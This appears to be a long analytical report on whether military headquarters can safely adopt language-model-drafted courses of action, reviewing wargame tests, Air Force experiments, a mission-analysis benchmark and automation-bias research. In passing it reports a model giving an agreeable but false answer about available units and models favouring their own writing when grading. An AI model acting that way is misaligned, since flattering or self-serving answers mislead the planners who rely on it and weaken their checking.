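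A draft can also change the judgment meant to check it. Kahneman and Klein discuss anchoring, the pull of the first number or idea a person sees. If researchers ask one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another group whether it costs more or less than $30,000, the groups' later estimates can be expected to differ by as much as $35,000. People confidently deny that the first question affected them. A commander who reads that the main attack should come from the north may then think of northern routes more easily.

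Neither case settles whether a model has expertise, but a headquarters doesn't need to know. Kahneman and Klein offered their conditions as the safe way to evaluate a judgment when its accuracy isn't known, in place of a track record. A headquarters can have a model plan the same attack five hundred times, which it couldn't ask of a general, so the model's results could justify trusting it even if it met neither condition. But the conditions rule out trusting it in advance on the ground that experienced commanders' first ideas are usually good.

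### What Klein has written about AI

In *The Difference Between Expertise and Experts* (Psychology Today, 2025), Klein listed five communities that question whether expertise matters. He called information technology the most vigorous because it presents generative AI and large language models as sufficient for complex tasks and often more competent than skilled people. He disagreed, writing that such views ignore some of the key strengths of skilled people. Klein, who developed the theory, would therefore be unlikely to support using it to justify a machine draft. But his opinion is not evidence about the quality of the drafts, and he runs a company that trains people in expert judgment.

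Klein's more detailed advice concerns an earlier kind of system. In *Lucidea's Lens*, a series on writers about knowledge management, Garfield reproduces Klein's tips for judging claims that machine learning beats experts. Klein's example is a program that assessed heart patients in an emergency department better than the physicians did. He pointed out that the program had learned from patients' outcomes, which the physicians seldom found out. He also suspected "smuggled expertise", meaning that the hospital records used by the program already contained the judgments of skilled staff. The program drew on 16,405 variables, but its performance levelled off at about 20, few enough to teach to people.

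The term "smuggled expertise" fits a language model's plan well, since whatever is good in the plan comes largely from what soldiers and historians have written. That weakens the claim that the machine replaces experience. It also weakens a strict form of the authorship reading, because the draft does come from experience, though not the commander's. Klein's complaint about unequal feedback is harder to apply, because in war neither the officer nor the model has had the follow-up that the physicians lacked.

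Klein accepts that machine learning can usefully add to human expertise. He and Kahneman also accepted that algorithms can replace human judgment in some tasks as long as people supervise them, but they warned that supervisors grow passive when an algorithm is in charge.

### How much the checking has to do

The example of a staff whose testing catches half of all flawed plans can be extended to cover weaker or stronger checking, and good plans that the staff wrongly rejects. Let *p* be the chance that the first option is adequate, *d* the chance that checking rejects a bad option, and *a* the chance that checking wrongly rejects a good one. Out of all the plans that pass and get adopted, the share that are bad is:

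(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) + *p*(1 − *a*)]

Suppose a commander's first option is adequate nine times in ten, so that of 1,000 first options, 900 are adequate and 100 are bad. If checking wrongly rejects a tenth of the adequate options and catches 70 percent of the bad ones, 810 adequate and 30 bad options pass. The headquarters then adopts 840 options, of which 3.6 percent are bad. The table keeps *a* at 0.1 and varies the rest. All the values are invented for illustration.

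| First option | Checking | *p* | *d* | Plans adopted per 1,000 | Bad plans among them | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Strong | 0.90 | 0.7 | 840 | 30 | 3.6% |
| Good | Weak | 0.90 | 0.3 | 880 | 70 | 8.0% |
| Mediocre | Weak | 0.70 | 0.3 | 840 | 210 | 25% |
| Very good | Weak | 0.97 | 0.3 | 894 | 21 | 2.3% |

The top row is what one might hope for from an experienced commander, who uses experience both to produce the option and to find its flaws. A novice who plans for himself is likely to be weak at both and falls in the third row. If he uses a model's draft, *p* no longer depends on him. With a mediocre model he stays in the third row, but with a very good one he moves to the fourth and does better than the experienced commander in the first. A strong enough model can therefore make up for weak checking, but with *d* at 0.3, its drafts need to be adequate about 95.5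 percent of the time to match the top row.

A headquarters could easily misread its own position if it judged by how often its drafts passed review. The first and third rows both show 840 of 1,000 plans adopted, though 3.6 percent of the plans are bad in one case and a quarter in the other.

An average *p* can also hide poor performance on the missions that matter most. Suppose a model's first answer is adequate 99 percent of the time on familiar kinds of missions, which make up nine in ten, and 79 percent of the time on the rest. Its average is 97 percent, but with weak checking, about 17 percent of the plans adopted on the unfamiliar missions would be bad.

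A staff's *d* can also change. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, review evidence that people tend to believe what they are told and give more weight to sources they see as authoritative, but judge better when they are warned or think more deliberately. A good model may lower *d* over time. *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, a Tuck School of Business podcast about a working paper, warns that the danger lies in AI that is generally reliable but inconsistent, because its users stop thinking. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in the *Journal of Expertise*, describe a new kind of expert who validates work without necessarily being able to do it. They observe that AI seems to be eroding the junior jobs in which people have learned to judge such work.

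At the table's *p* of 0.97, only 3.3 percent of adopted plans would be bad even if checking caught no bad plans and rejected a tenth of the good ones. At a *p* of 0.7, the same failure would raise that share from 25 to about 32 percent.

### Why three drafts may be no better than one

When a model's drafts are only mediocre, the staff can ask for three. If each draft has a 70 percent chance of being adequate, independent of the others, the chance that all three are inadequate is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. The staff would then almost always have at least one adequate plan.

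The staff still has to find a good draft. If nobody can tell the drafts apart and the staff picks one at random, it has a bad plan 30 percent of the time, as before. If the staff instead runs each draft through the same check and adopts the first that passes, a quarter of the adopted plans are still bad with *d* at 0.3 and *a* at 0.1, because each draft that passes is as likely to be bad as a single draft that passed. The extra drafts only make it less likely that the staff ends up with no plan.

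The improvement comes from comparing the drafts. If the staff is twice as likely to choose any given adequate draft as any given bad one, it picks a bad plan about 21 percent of the time. If the staff can always recognize an adequate draft, that falls to 2.7 percent.

The faults are also likely to be related when one model writes all three drafts from one description. Suppose that in 20 percent of cases the description leaves out something decisive, such as a destroyed bridge, and every draft fails. In the remaining cases each draft is adequate 87.5 percent of the time, so its overall rate is again 70 percent. Even a perfect judge would then find no adequate plan in about 20 percent of cases.

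Three drafts with the same fault can also be worse than one, because their agreement looks like confirmation. Kahneman and Klein warn that redundant, flimsy evidence produces too much confidence, and Allred and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated repeated statements as truer. A staff that wants three useful drafts could have different officers write the descriptions separately, so that one officer's omission doesn't affect all three drafts.

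## Tests of the plans that language models write

To decide whether to work from a machine draft, a headquarters needs to know how often the model's first plan was adequate, who judged it, and what they compared it with. Few tests have been published, and many of them used models that developers have since replaced. Several also posed smaller problems than planning a brigade attack, such as choosing a weapon for a single target.

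### A river crossing in StarCraft

Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory describe an often-cited test in *COA-GPT* (2024). They gave GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, a written description of a mission, a few lines of doctrine and the exact position of every unit on both sides. A task force had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy the defenders and seize an objective on the far side. A second version used GPT-4-Vision, which could also read a map image. The model gave each friendly unit one order, and the researchers played out the battle in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game.

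A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit that died or retreated across a bridge. The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. With no human help, the plans written from text alone scored better on average than AI systems trained specifically for this battle, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated fights. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 percent below an expert human player.

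That best version had received human feedback. After the first draft, the researchers told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. After the second, they told it to send only the scout to one of the bridges and to split the ground force into two groups that would attack the enemy's artillery. They gave the same two instructions for every plan, and scores rose and varied less. But those instructions contain most of a plan. The improvement shows that someone who already knows how to win can get a model to write out the plan, which is little evidence of how good the model's own first idea is.

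Friendly losses were also higher under these plans than under any other method. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because each unit followed its opening order to the end, while the human player could redirect units throughout. The enemy was easy to plan against, since its ground units moved to fixed positions and fired at whatever came into range. Goecks and Waytowich write that future work needs an opponent with intentions and a strategy.

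### Plausible drafts from o1 and GPT-4o

Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, tested later OpenAI models with human players. The researchers were from CAE, which makes military simulators, and Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Players had to protect a guarded site using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. The reasoning model o1 wrote an overall plan in about two minutes, o1-mini turned it into the next step as events unfolded, and GPT-4o answered the player's questions.

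The researchers read the logs and found most of the suggestions credible, but did not measure their accuracy. The o1 model had also received a list of the coming threats before it wrote its plan, which would not be available against a real enemy. The ten players were CAE employees with no military experience. When threats came quickly, players with the assistant investigated 67 percent of them, compared with 84 percent without it. They resolved about the same share either way, 41 and 42 percent. Price and colleagues think that reading the assistant's text distracted players from the simulation. They also say the task may have been too simple for anyone to need advice.

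Some answers were wrong. GPT-4o placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water. A player who asked whether more armed units were available was told yes, though there was only one.

Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, came closer to ordinary staff work by trying to automate the development of courses of action for a battalion. They used Palantir's commercial platform AIP and a model they had fine-tuned on manuals and other military documents. Senior military professionals wrote the test scenarios. The system showed promise on some of them, but it misread data and handled graphics poorly, which is a serious weakness because planners normally work out and brief a course of action on a map. Its outputs were also inconsistent, so someone who adopted its first plan might have received a different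 one by asking again.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which officers used Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o. In a wargame about the Pacific, the first plan Donovan recommended looked valid but ignored limits on resources, and the players took half an hour to notice. In an exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack, neither the students nor the model's output raised the question of Taiwan.

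The Taiwan case is too weak to support Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that generative models cannot reason about situations without precedent. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, the students also missed it in their papers, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal. The case does show that a model can leave a gap in the user's description unfilled, even on a subject its training text must have covered at length.

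### The Air Force's comparison with people

The US Air Force has published the most favourable figures, which come from a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week sprint, software companies build tools for one part of managing an air battle, and military crews work on the same problems.

| Experiment | Problem | AI tools | People | Judged viable |
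|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Matching weapons and aircraft to a target | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 3 options in about 16 minutes | Accuracy about equal |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Planning a response to a battle problem | Under one minute | About 19 minutes | Best tool 97%, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked tasks, including COA generation | Five or six taskings with a tool's help | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | No figure released |

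Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force gave the speeds for DASH-2 in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, and said that not all of the machine's options were viable. He said one kind of error was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor when the target was under cloud. The Department of War gave a more positive account, reporting that two companies had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with people's.

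The figures for DASH-3 come from *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official DVIDS article. The Air Force published the share of adequate first drafts only for the best tool, 97 percent. A model whose first drafts were adequate that often would need only loose checking, but the other tools may need more. The Air Force also did not name the companies or their models, so we can't tell which tools were language models or how they compare with current ones.

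Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, listed more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of background, which people tended to forget under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the narrative documents into a form its software could use, and the one-minute figure excludes that work. Producing options is only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in making an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

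These conditions are nearly the opposite of those in which Klein's fire officers relied on recognition, so the crews' 48 percent doesn't show how an experienced planner would do on a familiar problem. That result does strengthen the case for a machine draft when the commander has no first idea of his own. Even then, the draft may not be ready to adopt. A participant in DASH-3 described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her something to build on.

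The successor experiment, MASH, chained three tools together. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment* (2026) that early results again showed faster decisions and that analysis was still under way. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later sprint that put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and collected data on workload.

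### What current models leave out

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty named models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on mission analysis, the step before anyone drafts a course of action. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells Donovan and so has an interest in military planning software, though the results were unfavorable to the models.

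Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Each model had to write a brief of up to 3,000 words. The experts wrote 1,257 requirements for grading the briefs. In one crisis, the United States is protecting Cuban civilians while preparing plans for regime change that nobody has yet authorised. One requirement is that the brief point out the tension between the two and the need to keep them apart.

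The score adds the weights of the requirements a brief meets, subtracts the weights of the listed mistakes it makes, and divides by the total weight of all the requirements. Suppose a scenario had three requirements, with weights of 9, 5 and 2, and one possible mistake with a weight of 9. A brief that met the first two requirements and avoided the mistake would score 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that met all three but made the mistake would score 7/16, or about 0.44.

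| Model | Developer | Items right | Weighted score | Listed mistakes per brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 62% | 0.574 | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 58% | 0.540 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 56% | 0.514 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53% | 0.485 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 41% | 0.340 | 5.0 |

Each score is uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction, so models with similar scores may not differ. Across all the models, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements whose answers were in a single document, 49 percent of those that combined several facts, and 33 percent of those that the planner had to infer. About six failures in ten were outright omissions, so a staff officer who checks the briefs only for wrong sentences would miss most of the failures.

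The models did best on constraints, where they met 72 percent of the requirements. They did worst on the questions a commander will need answered before he decides (31 percent) and the points at which he will have to decide (38 percent). Those two parts of a plan would help a commander notice, as the captain in the burning house did, that events were not going as expected.

The result doesn't show that a human staff would do better. Nobody wrote a human brief for comparison, because writing one takes a planning team a week or more. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.078 without the word limit, so the limit accounts for some of the omissions. The grader was another language model, GPT-5.6, whose verdicts matched the majority of four trained planners 78 percent of the time. The planners agreed only moderately with one another, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They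 agreed least about the listed mistakes, so the counts of mistakes are less reliable than the counts of omissions.

A headquarters may also receive no usable draft. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine of the model's fifty briefs mid-sentence, including all those for one crisis.

### Is the first draft the best one?

If a staff requests the same plan three separate times, the first draft has a one in three chance of being the best. It may omit details that another draft includes. Claude Opus 5 wrote three briefs on the Cuban crisis from a packet listing seven governments that had offered help or agreed to receive refugees. The first brief cited the relevant paragraph three times but referred only to "willing regional partners", while another named all seven governments.

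How much a staff loses by stopping at the first draft depends on how much the drafts vary and how well the staff can judge them. If the quality of a model's drafts for one mission follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, the best of three drafts will be about 0.85*s* better than a single draft on average, and the best of eight about 1.42*s* better. The staff gets the whole gain only if it always picks the best one. If its ratings correlate with the drafts' real quality at *r*, it can expect *r* times that gain. With three drafts and *r* at 0.5, choosing the top-rated one gains about 0.42*s*.

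None of these tests gives a usable value of *s* for a current model's courses of action. In the StarCraft test, most of the variation in scores came from differences among the five plans, because the game behaves almost the same way each time. But that test covered only one small battle and used an old model.

Combining drafts can help too, if they leave out different things. If two briefs each meet a random half of the requirements, together they meet three quarters on average, but if both meet the same half, the second adds nothing. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues averaged each model's briefs within a scenario, so their scores don't show how much the briefs overlap. The overlap could be calculated from the verdicts they released on every requirement in every brief.

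DASH-2 gives an example of a fault that additional drafts would probably repeat. According to the Department of War, a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent, so at least two thirds of its invalid recommendations had the same cause. If someone had asked the tool for a thousand more options, many would have had the same fault unless someone had first found and removed the cause.

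Asking for three plans in a single answer differs from asking for them separately, because the model writes the second plan with the first in its context. In the StarCraft study, the model's standing instructions required each plan to differ significantly from the others, but the experiment asked for only one at a time. When a model writes several plans in one answer, the first could be the best, as with chess masters' moves, and the later ones could be worse because they have to be different. Researchers could check by having experts grade the plans without knowing their order, as they did with chess moves. Until someone does this, there is no evidence to support using take-the-first with language models.

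A reasoning model such as o1, which took about two minutes to produce its plan in the CAE and Dstl study, may already have chosen the first plan it shows over others that the staff never sees. If so, a staff that adopts that plan is not really doing single-option planning.

More of this hidden work doesn't reliably produce a better brief. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran five models at low and high reasoning effort. At high effort the models wrote ten to a hundred or more times as much intermediate text, but their scores changed by at most 0.08, in either direction. The chess players below master level, by contrast, chose better moves when they had more time. Mission analysis may gain less from extra thought than chess does, and the word limit may have kept some of the benefit out of the briefs. Still, a staff shouldn't assume that a model that reasoned for longer has already compared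 the options for it.

### An enemy who chooses his reply

A plan's quality depends partly on how the enemy responds. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, measured this effect in a small simulation with 50 invented scenarios. Simple programs generated both sides' plans by picking actions at random, so the results concern the testing method and not any language model.

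When the enemy used one random reply, the friendly side won 46 of the 50 simulated battles (92 percent). When the enemy generated eight replies and used the strongest, the same friendly plans won 41 (82 percent). The researchers also scored the two sides' plans against each other, with 0.5 meaning that they were equally good. The friendly plans scored slightly above 0.5 against a single reply (0.516), but below it when the enemy could choose between two replies (0.498) or among sixteen (0.479).

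The numbers depend on scoring rules the researchers invented and wouldn't carry over to a real battle. But the effect is in the expected direction, and it means that a success rate against a fixed enemy, like the one in StarCraft, probably overstates success against a real enemy, who can also use a language model to look for replies.

Simulations score only what their designers decide to count. The StarCraft score counted bridges crossed and units destroyed, but not fuel, time or civilians. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for military decisions, argues that judging models by enemy casualties or ground gained can reward plans that win by attrition, and that tests should also cover the legal limits on force. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, counted strikes on civilian targets in simulated campaigns. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 per simulation, and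 Google's Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Both models are old now, but the gap shows that models with similar win rates could differ widely in how often they strike civilian targets.

Expert ratings can cover law, supply and much else that a game leaves out, but experts rate a plan without learning how it would turn out. When they rate it as credible or viable, as in the CAE and DASH tests, they are judging whether it looks like it would work. Language models are good at producing text that looks right, so these ratings may favor their plans over a tired officer's handwritten ones.

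### Asking a model to check its own plan

A staff can ask the model to wargame its draft or list the draft's weaknesses. This takes a few seconds and resembles how Klein's commanders tested an option by imagining carrying it out. None of the tests in this section measured how many real flaws a current model finds in its own course of action, so the evidence is indirect.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that having a model criticize and revise its answers has improved results in coding, puzzles and text-based games. Unlike battle plans, those tasks have answers that software can check. They also cite evidence that models tend to favour their own writing when they act as judges.

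That favouritism was slight in *MA-Bench* itself, where GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 graded the same briefs and none favoured its own developer's models by more than 0.03. Each graded against a list of specific requirements that human experts had written. This suggests that a model can check plans fairly well when someone who knows the mission specifies what to look for. Without such a list, it would have to infer what a sound plan needs, and the models did worst at inferring such things.

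The wording of the request also matters. The player who asked whether there were more armed units got the agreeable answer, and an officer who asks whether the plan is sound may get one too. He will probably learn more if, as in a premortem, he asks the model to assume the plan has failed and explain why. A model can always write some explanation, though, so the staff would still have to sort the real weaknesses from the invented ones.

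In a simulation by Vidra and colleagues, criticism and revision improved plans' scores without making the plans clearly harder to beat. Five programs each proposed a plan, others criticized the plans by proposing enemy replies, and a referee revised the two strongest by adding actions to counter the most dangerous reply. The referee's formula favored a revised plan in 76 percent of scenarios. But revision reduced the pressure the enemy could apply by only 0.002, with a margin of error that included zero. The friendly side won 82 percent of the battles, the same share it had won with unrevised plans against an enemy with eight replies. The researchers did not test the version in their repository that uses a language model.

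Verification by a language model has a similar weakness, according to *IFPV* (2026), which proposes a planning system with a detailed battle simulator. Without a simulator and measured results, the check may only test whether the text is plausible. A simulator can show that a column runs out of fuel before it reaches the river, even if the plan's author assumed otherwise. A model that wargames its own plan in words only adds to the text it already has. If the planner's description omits that a bridge was destroyed, the plan will use the bridge, and the tanks will probably cross it in the written wargame.

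Human mental simulation can miss things too, as it did with the ladder belt in the highway rescue. But that commander could see the woman hanging from the sign, so he had more information than a written account would have given him. A model connected to a good simulator, current maps and unit reports would be better able to test a plan than one that only rereads its own draft. Even without these, a model can work through a dozen enemy responses in a few minutes, a step tired people often skip, and give the staff a list to test.

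## What people do when handed a machine's plan: experiments and staff exercises

On the recognition reading of the theory, a commander may adopt a machine's draft because his experience lets him see whether it is sound. The direct test would be to give experienced staffs plans written by a language model, some with serious faults planted in them, and count how many faults the staffs catch. The nearest experiments come from aviation, missile planning, medicine and teaching, and several long predate language models.

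### Airline pilots and a suggested route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied pilots who had to change course in flight because of thunderstorms. The 30 volunteers came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each worked through the same four problems on a computer that displayed weather, winds and air routes.

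Ten pilots had to sketch their own routes, and the computer then calculated fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route that stayed within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The computer showed the last ten a suggested route at the start, though they could still ask for others or sketch their own.

| Problem | The computer's route | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
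|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable, close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | Good: north, with tailwinds | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | Poor: east, between two severe storms | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | Shorter, with some risk from the storm | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The figures show how many pilots in each group chose the computer's route or, in problems 2 and 4, one in the same direction. In the third problem, the most relevant here, the software treated the weather forecast as certain and so proposed flying through a gap between two Texas thunderstorms that could easily have grown together. Of the ten pilots who were automatically shown this route, four chose it, compared with one of the ten who had to sketch their own. With groups this small, a difference that large would appear about three times in ten even if the suggestion had no effect,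 so the result is only weak evidence that it influenced pilots.

The pilots who took the poor route had considered alternatives. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out at least two different kinds of route in detail, compared with five of the ten sketchers. Several of them found the better western route, saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence on its last third, and rejected it for that reason. They then went back to the eastern route without questioning its forecast. One told the researchers afterwards that he would have preferred to go west. A staff that draws up its own alternative to a machine draft could make the same mistake if it looks hard for faults in the alternative and adopts the draft by default when the alternative fails.

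The first problem suggests why sketching helped. Pilots who sketched a northern route had to choose each leg in turn. Where the direct leg ran close to the forecast storm, they began to wonder whether the storm might move. Six of the ten sketchers chose a wider path. Pilots who received a finished route mostly looked at it on a map of the whole country and decided that it was fine. It was fine in this case, so accepting it did no harm. Layton and colleagues had not foreseen this difference between the groups, and they admitted that they too had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast.

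The second problem had the opposite result. Headwinds made the southern route slower, but four of the ten sketchers chose it anyway, using about 3 percent more fuel and taking eight minutes longer. Three sketchers had never looked at the wind display. In the third problem, one sketcher flew all the way around the storms and used 24 percent more fuel than he needed to. Planning by hand helped these pilots understand the risks but made them less likely to find the efficient route.

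The researchers found no apparent link between a pilot's flying experience and his performance. Thousands of hours in the air did not reliably protect the pilots from a bad suggestion, but because all the pilots were experienced, this doesn't show that expertise is useless for checking a plan.

The later *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (1997) covered 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton concluded that a computer's suggestion, if it came early in a person's own work on the problem, could influence how that person assessed the situation and judged the alternatives. The recognition reading assumes that seeing a plan leaves the commander's view of the situation unchanged, which was not a safe assumption for these professionals.

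### Ninety seconds to replan a missile strike

*Effects of Time Pressure* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on whether people rely on a machine more when time is short. Volunteers, mostly students, had five minutes to match missiles on ships to planned missions. Each missile had to have the right warhead and navigation equipment. A good plan also put the most important missions first, used the missiles most likely to hit, and drew on ships due back in port soonest. On request, the software could produce a whole plan that always met the warhead and navigation requirements but was usually not the best one available.

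Each volunteer did the task twice. In one session, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes, reversing the missions' priorities and leaving ninety seconds to replan. In the 16 usable sets of results, the odds of using the software were twice as high in that session as in the other (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither overall scores nor the sequences of actions people used to build their plans differed detectably between the two sessions.

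The participant who scored best under pressure thought the software's plan was good enough. He called it up after the new orders arrived and improved it by reassigning a pair of missiles. Others refused to use the software because they knew its plans were imperfect, and the researchers had the impression that the new orders affected these people most. Several said afterwards that they should have used the automation but had been under too much pressure to think of it.

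This experiment gives the strongest support, among the older ones, for adopting a machine's plan and adjusting it. But the participants knew that the software could not break a fixed rule, as a language model might, so there was no serious error for them to catch. Boussemart and colleagues also noticed that people who started from a finished plan usually improved it only a little, because they weren't very familiar with the data behind it.

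### Army officers who tested their own plans

In a US Army study from around 1990, the machine tested plans rather than proposing them. Leddo, O'Connor and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress*, asked 56 serving officers to recommend a course of action for an American division. Some worked alone as the division's operations officer, and others worked in pairs, with one as the intelligence officer. The opening briefing said that an enemy tank army would probably fight in a different sector. It was actually coming to theirs, which officers could discover by studying the intelligence.

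With the tank army present, the enemy had nearly three times the division's strength. The researchers therefore judged that the division should defend, although the Army had no official solution to the scenario. Half of the individuals and pairs could use two aids. One displayed intelligence about enemy units. The other was a simple wargaming program in which the officers entered friendly and enemy forces with their missions, and the program calculated casualties and how far the front line would move. Five of the 18 with access to the aids did not use them, and the table omits those five.

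| Who planned | Found the tank army | Chose to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals without aids | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Individuals with aids | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Pairs without aids | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Pairs with aids | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The aids helped officers find the enemy tank army. Nine of the 13 individuals and pairs who used them found it, compared with six of the 18 who had none. Aided officers also considered more courses of action, an average of 4.3 compared with 1.8. Yet every aided pair chose to attack, including the six that knew the tank army was there.

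Leddo and colleagues report that many of these pairs left parts of the enemy force out of the wargame, arguing that those units would not join the defence against this attack. The program then showed the attack succeeding. The researchers suspected groupthink, made worse by a tool that seemed to confirm the pair's optimism. That explanation rests on anecdotes and eight pairs, but the difference in choices between aided and unaided pairs is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .002).

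A staff that tests a machine's draft in a simulator, or asks a language model to wargame it, also decides which enemy units to include and how they will behave. If the staff already likes the draft, it can, without meaning to, set up a test that the draft will pass. Officers in the Army study who used the aids also said they accepted the results and assumed they were valid.

### Faulty advice from language models

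Much of the recent evidence on people who check a language model's work comes from medicine, because a well-documented case has a known diagnosis, so researchers can tell whether a doctor was right to overrule the model. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's advice and overlook evidence against it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in which doctors trained in AI could choose to consult a model's advice. The trial's registered plan, *Trust or Verify?*, lists the model as ChatGPT-4o and the year as 2025. Half of the doctors received error-free advice on six cases. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 percent with error-free advice and 73.3 percent with the errors, according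 to the medical newsletter AI-Rx.

If the whole difference arose in the three faulty cases, accuracy there fell by about 23 points, to around 62 percent, so the doctors resisted much of the bad advice but followed enough of it to make their diagnoses substantially less accurate. The newsletter attributes the drop to "AI exposure", but both groups had the AI, so the trial measured the effect of the errors. It didn't test whether the doctors would have done better with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarizes an experiment with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy below the level people reached unaided. It also cites separate research in which junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong AI outputs more often.

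*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that shows how much experience can help. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

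| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, as the recognition account predicts. But they were still wrong more than half the time, on a task they did for a living. The suggestion was only a category on a fixed scale, whereas a language model's plan comes with paragraphs of fluent reasoning, which might make the plan easier to check or more persuasive.

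*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models respond to security-scanning software, reviews the earlier research on people. Explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but they reduce this over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task. It is comparatively easy to check a plan for a missing bridge, but not to check its forecast of the enemy's reply.

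Experts did somewhat better at judging a machine's assessments of teaching. In *EduPanel* (2026), a group of language models rated videos of lessons, and human experts said how far they agreed with each rating. The researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 percent of errors that were two points off, 41 percent of those three points off, and 55 percent of those four points off. They caught 51 percent of false positives and 40 percent of false negatives.

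If a staff checked plans as well as those experts checked ratings (*d* = 0.44, *a* = 0.10) and seven drafts in ten were adequate, about a fifth of the plans it adopted would be bad. If nine drafts in ten were adequate, about 6.5 percent would be bad. These figures are hypothetical, since nobody knows whether checking a lesson rating resembles checking a course of action.

### Cases where checking worked

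Some reviewers think automation bias looks worse in experiments than it is at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of those that found it used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who had no stake in the answers and often no knowledge of the subject. Two more used experts, such as medical students, but gave them tasks unlike their real work. Three studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. The four that found no bias also gave experts tasks that suited them.

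On this evidence, an experienced planner checking a draft for a real operation might do much better than the student or online volunteer in a typical experiment. But the comparison was not itself an experiment, and the studies differed in many ways besides who took part. The mammogram study is a serious exception, because its participants were radiologists doing a radiologist's job. Planning may also be especially prone to the bias, since a course of action is largely a prediction about what the enemy will do. According to the survey, predicting outcomes tends to increase the bias because such tasks are harder.

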